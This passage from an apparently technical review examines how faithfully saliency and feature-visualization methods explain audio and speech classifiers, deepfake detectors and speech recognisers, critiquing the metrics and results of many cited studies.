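| Grad-CAM | 8.50 | 10.11 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| L-MAC | 36.25 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned for sound quality | 27.12 | 3.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

L-MAC clearly performs best, but its Input Fidelity is 0.42. For the other 58% of clips, an auditor who played the explanation would hear kept sound that the classifier labelled differently from the full recording.

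The Average Drop column is hard to reconcile with the formula. Plain saliency's figure would mean the kept sound retained about 84% of the original score, yet the predicted class changed for 93% of clips. The column may instead list drops in percentage points, not divided by the starting score.

Gradient methods also score low partly because the values in their masks are so small. In a related trial with white noise, the average mask weight was 0.016 for plain saliency and 0.004 for SHAP, compared with 0.06 for L-MAC and 0.18 for Grad-CAM. Multiplying a recording by a plain saliency map leaves it almost silent. Gradient saliency was not designed to extract a sound that could stand alone, so its failure here shows that it makes a poor time-frequency mask, but not that its importance scores are wrong.

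These results are circular because L-MAC's training objective is nearly the same as the test. Training for the scores would be right if they measured faithfulness perfectly, but if unfaithful explanations can also score well, a method trained on the scores is the most likely to produce them. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) gives a reason to worry about this. It shows that for most images, it is possible to choose pixels to keep so that the network confidently gives a different label from its original one. A kept part that supports the classifier's answer is therefore weak evidence unless the same method fails to produce equally good support for wrong answers. Running that check on L-MAC would mean training decoders to produce support for "rain" from clips that the classifier labeled "dog bark".

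Paissan and colleagues' best reply is to test L-MAC on sounds unlike its training data. On mixtures of two ESC-50 clips, L-MAC's Average Increase was 60.63, against 14.12 for Grad-CAM. Its Input Fidelity rose to 0.81 on these mixtures, 0.83 with added speech and 0.86 with white noise, although the noise cut the classifier's accuracy to 38.6%. It isn't obvious why L-MAC kept the predicted class so much more often on unfamiliar mixtures than on familiar ones. In the white-noise trial, deleting the 6% of the spectrogram that L-MAC highlighted lowered the score by 0.33, while deleting everything lowered it by 0.34. This is good evidence that the decoder found something the classifier needed and didn't just highlight as much as possible.

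L-MAC's lead is smaller on UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises. With speech added, Grad-CAM had higher Input Fidelity (0.91 against L-MAC's 0.86) and a smaller Average Drop, though it kept 61% of the spectrogram and L-MAC kept 26%.

In a user study, 15 people rated explanations from 0 to 100 on how well they matched the part of the recording that belonged to the predicted class. Participants were shown the class and told to consider audio quality too. On five new mixtures, L-MAC averaged 64.0 and Listen to Interpret, the earlier method by Parekh and colleagues, averaged 50.8. On four recordings from the earlier method's website, the averages were closer, at 59.1 for L-MAC and 55.1 for Listen to Interpret.

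Fine-tuning L-MAC to stay closer to the original audio raised its rating on the new mixtures from 64.0 to 66.7 but lowered its Average Increase on such mixtures from 60.63 to 37.62. People preferred the version that did worse on the tests of faithfulness. The ratings are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness, and that evidence is not strong because it comes from only nine recordings and 15 raters.

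L-MAC also passed the weight-randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues used on images, because its maps lost their focus as the classifier's layers were randomized. This is unsurprising, since the decoder uses those layers' outputs and was never trained on randomized ones. The result for Grad-CAM is more informative, because it passed on images but its maps stayed practically unchanged on this audio classifier.

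### Checking maps against missing frequency bands

*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* tests saliency maps without turning them into masks. It covers 14 types of machine, including fans, valves and toy trains, with 1,000 training clips and 200 test clips for each type. A network trained only on normal recordings gives each new recording an anomaly score based on how far its internal representation of that recording lies from those of the normal ones.

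The researchers divided the spectrogram into five bands, each 1,600 Hz wide, and set one band at a time to zero. The change in the anomaly score served as the measure of how much the network depended on that band. They then averaged each saliency map within the same five bands and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

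Here $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ is the number of items. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For a clip with five bands, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking gives $1-12/120=0.9$.

| Method | Overall agreement | Lowest and highest for a machine type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 to 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 to 0.922 |
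| Integrated Gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 to 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input) | 0.400 | 0.090 to 0.751 |

Occlusion leads partly because it works in the same way as the band-removal test, as the researchers acknowledge. The comparison among the other three is fairer. Grad-CAM's inconsistency is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use a single map. It ranked the bands almost correctly on toy cars but tended to rank them backwards on toy trains.

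Some of the exact figures look inconsistent. For one machine type, the paper gives a correlation of 0.595 with a p-value of 0.861 for Integrated Gradients, and −0.154 with a p-value of 0.000 for Grad-CAM. If both used the same number of clips, the stronger correlation should have the smaller p-value. The five bands are also very wide, and because the test ignores time, a map could rank them all correctly while highlighting the wrong moment. In the bank's case, the caller's "yes" and the television would each spread over several bands, so this test couldn't separate them.

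A second experiment retrained the network without each band in turn. Without the lowest band, the area under its ROC curve fell from 73.5% to 63.0% on the development machines, where guessing would score 50%. Without the highest band, it rose to 76.8% on those machines but fell from 72% to 69% on a different set. Retraining shows whether a band contains useful information, while removing the band without retraining shows whether the existing network responds to it. For some machines, the network responded to high frequencies that made its detection worse. A faithful map should highlight those frequencies, even though an engineer would call them noise.

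### Silence is also a sound

All these tests must replace the deleted cells with something, usually zeros. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) found that covering 40% of an image moved the network's internal representation well away from those of normal images. A model's score can fall after such an edit because the evidence it used is gone, or because the input no longer resembles its training data.

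Audio classifiers also have learned responses to the usual replacements, and none of those tested here was neutral. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) replaced 1,100 recordings completely, leaving at most the original spectrogram's phase or average levels. Their classifiers recognise the 527 kinds of sound in AudioSet, a large collection of labelled clips. Given zeros, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer predicted "silence" with a confidence of 0.61. Its top prediction was "mains hum" for 857 of the clips when each frequency was held at its average level, and "white noise" for 969 when the replacement was random noise. For zeros, one convolutional network's top prediction was "music", with a confidence of 0.19.

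One of Paissan and colleagues' UrbanSound8K results may show the same problem. With speech added, deleting the part that L-MAC highlighted lowered the score for the correct class by 0.90, but deleting the entire spectrogram lowered it by only 0.83. If those figures are right, the classifier scored the correct class higher on an empty spectrogram than on the sound that remained after the highlighted part was deleted.

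García-Peguinho and colleagues also measured what happens when part of the recording remains. They treated the model's 527 outputs as a point in space and drew a line from the point for the fully replaced clip to the point for the original. If $\mathbf d$ is that line and $\Delta\mathbf v$ is the movement from the fully replaced clip to a partly restored one, then

$$\tau=\frac{\Delta\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf d}{\lVert\mathbf d\rVert^2},\qquad d_\perp=\lVert\Delta\mathbf v-\tau\mathbf d\rVert$$

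where $\tau$ is the progress along the line and $d_\perp$ is the distance away from it. On average, the sideways distance was between 41% and 77% of the total movement, depending on the model and the replacement. LIME and SHAP follow the score for one class, so they miss most of this.

A good model should produce some sideways movement, so the high percentages alone don't show a problem. Suppose a clip contains a dog and rain, and the model's outputs for the two are (3, 3) for the full clip and (0, 0) for an empty one. If an edit removes the dog and leaves the rain, the ideal output is (0, 3). By the formula, $\tau$ is 0.5 and the sideways distance is 2.12 out of a total of 3, or 71%, although the model has made no mistake. For at least some combinations of model and replacement, the main sideways direction stayed much the same however much of the recording remained, which is stronger evidence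 of a problem. For one network, with zeros as the replacement, a single direction accounted for 32% of the sideways variation, pooled over all the clips.

The choice of replacement changes explanations as well as scores. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) explained a singing-voice detector with SLIME, the audio version of LIME, using five replacements: zeros, two kinds of near-silence, the clip's average level, and noise. For each of eight excerpts, they compared the three most influential of ten segments under each replacement and found little overlap. Eight excerpts is a small sample, but García-Peguinho and colleagues' results make the finding easy to believe.

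One remedy is to replace the removed sound with something that appeared in the model's training data. In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used noise as loud as the recording itself in their deletion tests, because their detector had trained on noisy speech. Zeros can suit models trained with SpecAugment, a technique that blanks out random strips of the spectrogram. García-Peguinho and colleagues found that this training roughly halved the variation in sideways movement when zeros were the replacement (from 14.6 to 7.5), but made little difference for the other two replacements.

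Another remedy is to retrain the classifier on spectrograms with deleted cells, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. Paissan and colleagues deleted the cells that L-MAC rated highest and trained a new classifier on what was left. Its accuracy fell faster than when cells were deleted at random. Retraining answers the objection about unnatural inputs but changes what the test measures, because the new classifier may not use the same evidence as the one L-MAC was explaining.

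### When the tests disagree

Grinberg and colleagues compared four attribution methods on their deepfake detector, including their own, GATR, which combines a transformer's gradients and attention weights. On a standard set of real and faked speech, GATR had the highest Average Increase (75.29), the lowest Average Drop (0.35) and the highest Input Fidelity (0.998). When noise replaced the moments each method had rated lowest, the detector worked best with GATR's ratings. But when noise replaced the highest-rated moments, the detector's performance fell most with GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP, which had an average error measure of 24.22 against 14.56 for GATR. The results followed the same pattern on a second set of recordings from more realistic conditions.

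The researchers chose GATR because it won on most of the scores. GATR was generally better at finding sound that was sufficient for the detector's decision, while GradientSHAP was generally better at finding sound that was necessary for it. An auditor who wants to know whether a voice agent would have moved the money without the "yes" should give more weight to the deletion tests, which measure necessity. GATR's lead on the keeping tests may also depend on how much sound it kept, which the comparison does not report. The researchers multiplied the recording by the heat map, so a nearly flat map would leave the recording almost unchanged.

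These figures also cannot be compared across studies. An Input Fidelity of 0.998 is much easier to reach for a detector with two possible answers than for a classifier with 50.

Speech recognition needs different scores because its output is a transcript. *SPES* (2024), which explains individual words by altering parts of the spectrogram, reports deletion scores of 79.71 and 75.22 for the coarse and fine versions of its method, and 65.02 for an older technique that uses bubbles of noise. *Listening with Attention* plots how the transcript worsens as the highest-rated frames are removed and recovers as they are restored, and calls these curves proxy evidence. Such curves usually depend only on the order of the scores, so a map that gives one frame nearly all the credit can get the same curve as one that spreads it evenly, although the two maps would look very different to an auditor.

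*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against relying on deletion scores. The study compared versions of LIME, SHAP and a random forest on recordings where the timing of each target sound was known, such as the kicks in a sequence of drum hits. On the drums, SHAP had the best deletion score but agreed least with the known positions of the kicks. The best replacement for removed audio also varied, since noise worked better for drums and zeros worked better for AudioSet clips. Known positions are an imperfect standard because a model might use only the start of a drum hit, but the ranking stayed the same when the researchers counted only the first part of each hit.

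Sounds that pass a keeping test on one model often fail on others. Kelly and Chockler took the sufficient signals for one music-genre classifier and ran them through other classifiers trained on the same ten genres. The others gave the same genre only about 26% of the time. Kelly and Chockler think this suggests that the models use different cues. The rate could also be low because some of the fragments were oddities that only the original network assigned to that genre, and the transfer rate alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

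### Removing a whole source

Many of these difficulties come from cutting holes in a finished recording. A researcher who makes the mixture from separate recordings can leave one out and get a natural sound with no holes. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (2026) does this with audio-language models. In one example, the researchers mixed a creaking door with footsteps and asked Qwen3-Omni-30B whether a door was creaking. The model's preference for "present" over "absent", measured as a difference in log-probability, was +3.63 for the mixture. Leaving out the door lowered it only to +2.87, so the model still reported a creak. Leaving out the footsteps lowered it to +0.88. The model's correct answer for the mixture had therefore depended more on the footsteps than on the door.

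A saliency map over the mixture could not have shown this as clearly, because the two sounds overlapped. The bank's auditor could run the same test on staged calls, with the caller and the television recorded on separate tracks. But the auditor has only the mixture for the call that led to the transfer, and software that separates the voices would introduce errors that could also affect the agent's response.

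## Tests by repetition and by known answers

Researchers can also check an explanation by repeating the measurement to see whether the map changes, or by setting up a case where they already know what the map should highlight. Neither test requires removing parts of a recording and measuring how the model's output changes.

### Nine training runs of one model

Shen and colleagues tested reliability by fine-tuning the same pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model with nine different random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training. They did this for three tasks: recognising a speaker's gender, identifying which of 40 people was speaking, and working out the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was 99% or higher on every task.

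The researchers then scored the same test clips on all nine models and compared the maps in pairs. Their measure, inter-seed agreement, is the share of top-scoring positions that two maps have in common:

$$\text{ISA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|T_i(n)\cap T_j(n)|}{|T_i(n)|}$$

Here $T_i(n)$ is the set of positions with the top 20% of scores in model $i$'s map of clip $n$, and $N$ is the number of clips. A two-second clip has about 100 frames of 20 ms, so each map has 20 top frames. If two maps share 9 top frames, their agreement is 0.45. Two maps with random scores would share 4 on average, for an agreement of 0.20.

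Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent of the four methods tested, but even its agreement stayed below 50% for most tasks, so more than half of what one model's map highlighted was missing from another's. Its best result was a median of about 0.7, for gender, when it scored the vectors leaving the convolutional block. LIME mostly did little better than random scores at this fine a resolution.

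Part of the lead for Integrated Gradients may come from its formula, in which each score has the input's difference from the baseline as a factor. That difference is the same for all nine models, so frames that differ a lot from silence get a boost in every map, whatever each model learned.

Under inter-seed agreement, two maps that highlight neighbouring frames count as disagreeing. Shen and colleagues pooled the scores over whole words, which should have fixed the problem if near misses were the main cause, but agreement on the command tasks still didn't pass 0.6 for any method. When they instead silenced one whole word at a time and measured the effect on the output, agreement on these tasks reached a level they consider acceptable, though it was lower for location than for action and object. They reason that removing a tiny slice of sound hardly changes the output, so the scores are mostly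 noise, while removing the word that carries the command changes it a lot. They found no consistently reliable combination of method and input for gender or speaker identity.

### Whether equally accurate models use the same evidence

Shen and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the methods because they assume that the nine models rely on similar evidence. All nine started from the same pretrained weights and gave nearly identical answers. The models agreed much less on clips that at least one of them got wrong. For gender, Fleiss' kappa on these clips was only 0.356, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. This is weak evidence against the assumption because, at 99.9% accuracy, each model made only two or three errors on about 2,400 test clips.

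Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) give a better reason for doubt in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They fine-tuned six copies of a speech recogniser built on a language model, each with a different random seed but the same initial trainable weights. On new audiobook recordings, which resembled the training data, the models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. Similar accuracy on audiobooks therefore didn't make the models equivalent, though they might still have used the same evidence on those recordings.

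In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) compared three detectors that use the same kind of speech encoder but different final stages. The detectors had equal error rates of 3.98% to 5.26%, measured where a detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects real speech. The researchers computed Integrated Gradients for 100 recordings and labelled the highest-scoring moments by ear and eye. The AASIST detector seemed to rely on silence and background sound, CA-MHFA on individual speech sounds, and SLS on word endings and the overall spectrum.

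They then checked these descriptions by editing the detectors' inputs. When they replaced the features of non-speech frames almost entirely with those of average real silence, AASIST accepted 99.99% of fakes at its usual threshold, SLS accepted 47%, and CA-MHFA accepted 5.5%. The three detectors evidently respond to different things, a conclusion that doesn't depend on the maps. But AASIST's equal error rate rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%, so with a reset threshold it could still tell real speech from fake about as well as before.

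The results of another edit fit the maps badly. Smoothing over the loudest speech sounds made almost no difference to CA-MHFA, whose maps pointed to speech sounds, but raised AASIST's equal error rate to 17.81%. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST reacted to the unnatural edit and that CA-MHFA switched to other sounds. Both explanations are possible, but if the maps are compatible with either result, the result isn't evidence for them.

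Maps can also disagree when the models and the method are both sound. Suppose a speaker's pitch indicates their gender equally well in all 100 frames of a clip. A correct map would be nearly flat, so tiny differences would decide which 20 frames ranked highest, and two correct maps could agree no better than chance. This could explain some of the low agreement for gender and speaker identity. The maps could still mislead a reader, who would see particular moments highlighted.

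An auditor usually has only one trained model, and plain gradients or Integrated Gradients will give the same map of it every time. If agreement between training runs is low, that map may still be correct for the audited model, but it may not apply to the next version, even if that version is just as accurate.

Methods that depend on sampling can also give different results when repeated on a single model. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimated Shapley values for audio-language models by dividing each ten-second clip into 20 windows. The windows can be revealed in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders, and the researchers could sample only five per clip. They draw conclusions only from averages over thousands of questions, and leave measuring how much repeated calculations vary to future work. An auditor who needs to explain one call can't reduce the noise by averaging over many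 questions.

### Four accounts of one deepfake detector

Different methods can also contradict each other about the same model. Grinberg and colleagues applied four methods to their deepfake detector. Although DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP are both versions of SHAP, DeepSHAP highlighted mainly the gaps between speech in one real recording, while GradientSHAP highlighted mainly the speech. The four methods also disagreed when the researchers averaged the scores over the whole ASVspoof 2019 dataset.

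The choice of baseline may explain much of this. The researchers compared each recording with 20 real utterances for DeepSHAP, but with digital silence (all zeros) for GradientSHAP. A silent baseline gives GradientSHAP the same problem as Integrated Gradients, because nearly silent moments score close to zero even if the detector depends on them. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that explanation methods also disagree on text models, even about the same model trained with the same seed, so at least some of the methods must add a bias of their own.

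Grinberg and colleagues tested which method was right by using recordings in which only some stretches of speech were fake. When the detector classifies such a recording as fake, a good map should give the fake stretches higher scores than the real ones. The other three methods did this, but GradientSHAP gave the fake stretches lower scores.

The difference was small, but the researchers scaled each method's results so that the largest became 1 or −1, which makes a slight preference look strong. The scaled figures (about 0.70 in one direction for real speech and 1.00 in the other for fake) imply that fake speech made up about 41% of the audio. A map that scored every moment equally would then put about 41% of its total score on fake speech. The methods' shares were 40% for GradientSHAP, 42% for Grad-CAM, 44% for GATR and 45% for DeepSHAP. GradientSHAP did not pick out the fake regions, and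 by this measure the other methods barely did. GATR did better on a second measure, with 51% of its top-ranked moments in fake speech.

Even a faithful map might not match the fake regions exactly, because a detector could recognise these recordings by the joins between real and fake speech. The map would then highlight the joins.

Grinberg and colleagues also used GATR to check claims that earlier researchers had based on small samples. One earlier study had looked at 100 recordings of each type of fake and concluded that the flaws might lie in vowels. On the fakes in ASVspoof 2019, unstressed vowels did score highest, with consonants second among the speech sounds. On a dataset of more realistic fakes, all types of vowel scored about the same and consonants scored lowest. Quiet speech, which includes the starts and ends of words, was the highest-scoring category in one dataset and the lowest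 in the other. For real recordings, the moments without speech scored highest in both datasets. If GATR is right, these results are a good reason not to generalise from a handful of maps, even carefully studied ones.

### Comparing fakes with their originals

The same group later built a more detailed answer key in *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations* (Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). They paired recordings of real speech with versions recreated by a vocoder, software that turns a spectrogram back into sound. The speaker, words and timing match, so any difference between the two spectrograms comes from the vocoder. They treated the 5% of spectrogram cells with the largest relative differences as the correct explanation.

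Three standard methods did very badly, with F1 scores of about 4 to 8 out of 100 on two datasets. F1 combines the share of highlighted cells that were correct with the share of correct cells that were highlighted. Highlighting 5% of the cells at random would score about 5. In one example, two fakes were made from the same original by different vocoders and had flaws in different places. The standard methods produced similar maps for both, which suggests that those maps followed the content of the recording.

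The researchers then trained diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, to draw the correct map. A model given the detector's internal features scored 46 and 50 on the two datasets, while one given only the fake's spectrogram scored 55 and 49.

The spectrogram version never uses the detector, so it can't be explaining the detector's decisions, yet it scores at least as well as the version that uses it. The problem is the answer key, which records where the vocoder changed the sound, when a detector may use only a few of those changes. Grinberg and colleagues argue that their detector must use the marked flaws because a diffusion model can locate them from its features, but a detector's features can contain information that its final layers ignore.

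They also tested faithfulness without leaving holes in the sound, by keeping the highlighted cells of the fake and filling in the rest from the matching real recording. On the first dataset, the detector kept its original answer for 31% of clips with the diffusion maps and 8% with GradientSHAP. On the second, the figures were 10% and 12%. The diffusion maps were far closer to the answer key on both datasets, so closeness to the key is a poor guide to what the detector used.

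### Planting the evidence

A more convincing approach is to train a model on a task where only one sound can give the answer. Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, added short bursts of noise to recordings of speech and trained a classifier to detect them. In the example they show, a SHAP map clearly highlights the burst. Bolaños and colleagues trained a network to detect the word "little" in audiobooks, and every method they tried located the word almost perfectly in the 50 clips they used. Standard methods can evidently work on sound when the evidence is brief and no other sound gives the answer.

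Most real tasks give a model several kinds of evidence, including some that it shouldn't use. In another experiment, Bolaños and colleagues added coughs to the "happy" recordings in a set of emotional speech. The classifier's area under the ROC curve for detecting happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943, because it could now use the coughs as a cue.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, built a larger test from real recordings. In one training set, every clip of applause also contained laughter. They trained five classifiers on pairs like this and tested each on clips without the extra sound. Four did significantly worse, which is good evidence that they had learned the extra sound as a shortcut. For water and other liquids paired with women's speech, average recall fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

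The researchers then kept only the highest-scoring 10% of each explained clip, had six audio-language models describe what was left, and used a language model to collect the descriptions that recurred. This method identified the shortcut for three of the four classifiers that had learned one. For the fourth, which had learned to use wind as a sign of birds, it produced only "continuous sound". The fifth pair, dogs with clocks, served as a control. Its classifier had not learned the shortcut, and none of the descriptions mentioned a clock. More controls would help, but this is some of the best evidence that maps of sound can reveal a fault worth fixing.

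Morais and colleagues made audio scenes with known event times and asked five audio-language models which sounds occurred, in what order and how often. For each model, between 67% and 73% of its wrong answers came with a map that gave the relevant sound more than its share of the score. A random map would do the same roughly half the time, so the result is less striking than it looks. Still, an auditor who saw the right sound highlighted couldn't conclude that the model had understood it or answered correctly.

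### Maps that match phonetics

Gupta and colleagues noticed that their noise-burst map got a low deletion score even though it highlighted the right part of the sound. A saliency map usually has fractional weights, so deleting what it highlights only makes the sound quieter. If the weights over the burst average 0.3, the burst keeps 70% of its amplitude, a drop of only about 3 decibels, and the classifier can still detect it.

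Their remedy for speech was to delete whole phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. Software finds where each phoneme starts and ends. The method then adds up or averages the map's scores within each phoneme and selects the highest-scoring phonemes across all frequencies. On a detector for fakes from the synthesiser FastSpeech 2, this raised the average deletion score for Integrated Gradients from 0.001 to 0.35.

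Most of the gain from 0.001 to 0.35 did not depend on the map, because deleting random phonemes scored 0.27. For another synthesiser, Tacotron 2, the score was 0.10 with Integrated Gradients and 0.037 with random phonemes, while plain gradients did worse than random at 0.015. Gupta and colleagues also chose the method's settings separately for each synthesiser, partly based on which scored better. The maps seem to contain some information about the detectors, but much less than the gain suggests.

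The phoneme maps gave high scores to fricatives, hissing sounds such as "s", which the researchers say synthesisers often get wrong. In *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) compared maps with phonetics much more thoroughly. They used SPES to explain a speech recogniser's output on 2,191 sentences it had transcribed correctly, and kept the top 3% of cells in each map. They checked whether those cells fell on the cues that phoneticians consider important. For vowels, these are mainly the first two formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another.

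| Cue | How often the map highlighted it, men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First formant of vowels | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| Second formant | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| Third formant | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| Fourth formant | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| Spectral peak of "sh" | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| Spectral peak of "f" | 20.3% | 8.4% |
| Burst of "t" | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| Burst of "p" | 22.1% | 22.0% |

Fucci and colleagues conclude that the recogniser relies on the same cues as human listeners. The pattern is what a phonetician would hope to see, but a map that simply followed energy might produce much the same table without any recogniser. SPES sorts cells by energy to form the groups it tests, and formants and spectral peaks are places where speech has a lot of energy. The lower formants are usually stronger than the higher ones, and "sh" has a clearer peak than "f". Comparing the results with an energy map, or with maps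 of a recogniser with random weights, would help to show whether the pattern comes from the recogniser.

Agreement with phonetics is a form of plausibility, because it compares a map with what people know about speech. It can't establish faithfulness unless the model works the way people expect, which is what's in question. A faithful map can also look implausible. For example, a map for the deepfake detector AASIST that highlighted the silences in a recording would look like a mistake to a phonetician, even though those silences strongly affected the score. Fucci and colleagues used only sentences without recognition errors, so they also left open whether the maps look different when the recogniser is wrong. If they don't, their match with phonetics doesn't help find mistakes.

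### Scoring words and tone of voice

In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024) apply occlusion to whole words instead of spectrogram cells. They silence each word in turn and measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls. For "turn up the bedroom heat", silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the location "bedroom" by 0.997, and silencing "up" lowered the probability of the action "increase" by 0.545. A second version uses LIME to silence several words at once, which helps when words are redundant.

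The researchers then ran deletion and keeping tests on the word scores. The table shows the average drops in probability for the LIME version and for random scores.

| Task | Top words silenced (higher is better) | Random scores | Only top words kept (lower is better) | Random scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action in English commands | 0.638 | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.483 |
| Object | 0.663 | 0.251 | 0.077 | 0.447 |
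| Location | 0.481 | 0.192 | 0.054 | 0.338 |
| Intent in Italian commands | 0.723 | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.558 |
| Emotion in English speech | 0.484 | 0.274 | 0.264 | 0.454 |

Unlike the phoneme results, these differences remain large after subtracting what random choices achieve. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge that the method and the test both work by silencing words, which gives the method an advantage over others that don't. Shen and colleagues found the same kind of word-level scores to be reliable across training runs, again for commands, which helps address this concern. The benefit is smallest for emotion, which a speaker can convey throughout a sentence.

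In a study, 35 people with knowledge of machine learning also found the explanations convincing, giving them an average plausibility rating of 3.13 out of 4 for English commands and 3.37 for Italian ones. All of them preferred the explanations to random scores, but that preference is easy to achieve when the answer, such as "bedroom", is a word in the command.

To study aspects of speech that words don't capture, Pastor and colleagues change the pitch or speed of the whole recording, or add noise or echo, and average the effect on the model's answer. On the English commands, added noise lowered the probability of the chosen object by 0.43 on average, while changes in pitch and speed lowered it by 0.07 or less. This method is useful for testing how fragile a model is but less useful for explaining a particular answer, because the added noise was never in the original recording and may have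 covered up the words.

Pastor and colleagues also leave out pauses because they assume pauses don't affect the classification. That assumption is reasonable for simple commands but not for deepfake detectors. For a speech-to-speech voice agent, it would rule out the caller's hesitation before "yes" as a possible cause of the agent's response.

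## Finding and synthesising the sounds that excite a model's units

Feature visualization aims to explain part of a network, rather than one answer about one recording as a saliency map does. Researchers can collect real clips or synthesise new sounds, and either method can produce audio that an auditor can play. Listening avoids some of the problems of reading spectrograms as pictures.

### Synthesis by gradient ascent

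Synthesis, also called activation maximisation, looks for the input $x^*$ that gives unit $i$ its highest activation $h_i$, and gets there in small steps:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x h_i(x;\theta),\qquad x_{n+1}=x_n+\alpha\nabla_x h_i(x_n;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\alpha$ is the step size. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the procedure adjusts the input to suit them.

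A toy unit shows why the result may not match any real sound. Suppose its activation is $3x_1-2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the levels of one frequency band at two neighbouring moments, and 0 is the average level. The gradient is always $(3,-2)$, so each step of gradient ascent raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, without limit. Subtracting a penalty of $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ from the activation creates a maximum at $(3,-2)$. This point describes the unit correctly, but overlapping windows make neighbouring cells of a real spectrogram similar, so there may be no sound whose levels differ this much.

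Image researchers add a prior, a rule that steers the search towards natural inputs. *DORA* (2022) lists several, including randomly shifting, rotating or scaling the image before each step, and penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. These rules suit photographs but can distort spectrograms. Rotating a spectrogram by 90 degrees turns a steady tone into a click, and penalising differences between neighbouring pixels would smear a voice's harmonics together.

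Krug and Stober (2020), in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, synthesised inputs using only simple penalties on the size of the input values. Their recogniser had 11 layers and turned mel spectrograms into letters. For each phoneme, they picked the five most responsive units in a layer and synthesised one input to excite all five. In the second layer, the synthesised spectrogram for the vowel in "cat" was bright near 700 and 1,900 Hz, which matched their averages of real recordings. The one for "t" showed several sudden drops in energy across most frequencies.

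Synthesis for deeper layers produced repetitive, unnatural patterns, which Krug and Stober left out because they were hard to interpret. Yet phonemes were best organised in these layers. When the researchers grouped phonemes by the activations they caused, sensible families appeared from the tenth layer on. Krug and Stober warn that stronger penalties during synthesis might produce patterns that look more natural but mislead.

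Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, had already tried a stronger prior, learned from speech. They trained an encoder to compress recordings of 35 spoken commands into short codes and a decoder to rebuild the speech from those codes. They then ran gradient ascent on the code instead of the spectrogram, so the decoder would keep the result speech-like. WaveNet, a neural vocoder, turned the spectrograms into audio. The table compares searches that started from random inputs.

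| Result | Without the decoder | With the decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier gives the target word | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| A second classifier also gives the target word | 7.6% | 67.5% |
| Words whose samples listeners rated above 1.5 out of 5 for clarity | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |

The second classifier had the same design and training as the first, and guessing would give the target word 2.9% of the time. Nearly everything the search found without the decoder was therefore peculiar to one network, whereas most samples made with the decoder contained something that both networks recognised.

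The listening results are less impressive. The average rating of 1.5 falls between completely unclear speech (1) and poor speech (2). Crowd workers also saw the intended word while rating, which could have made it easier to hear. WaveNet, which had learned to produce speech, might have added some speech-like quality of its own. When Soomro and colleagues started from real recordings instead of noise, the samples made without the decoder sounded better than those made with it (3.58 against 2.97), because the decoder smoothed away detail.

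If an auditor used this method to synthesise a sound for a unit in a voice agent and heard "yes", the word might have come from the unit, but the decoder would have produced much of what made it sound like speech.

### Collecting real clips

Searching real clips for those that most excite a unit requires no prior. In Jasper, a convolutional speech recogniser, the top 20 half-second clips for a shallow unit often share a phoneme. For many shallow units, at least 19 of the 20 also come from speakers of the same sex. If men and women supplied equal numbers of clips, a random set of 20 would be that lopsided about once in 25,000 draws. In deeper layers, this imbalance fades and the clips contain longer words.

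The clips are only moderate evidence that Jasper gradually discards the voice and assembles sounds into words. A layer can keep information about a speaker's sex in a pattern across many units, even if no single unit favours one sex. Shallow units also take in less sound than deep ones and respond to only a small part of each clip, so the word in a clip may have little to do with why the clip ranked highly for a shallow unit.

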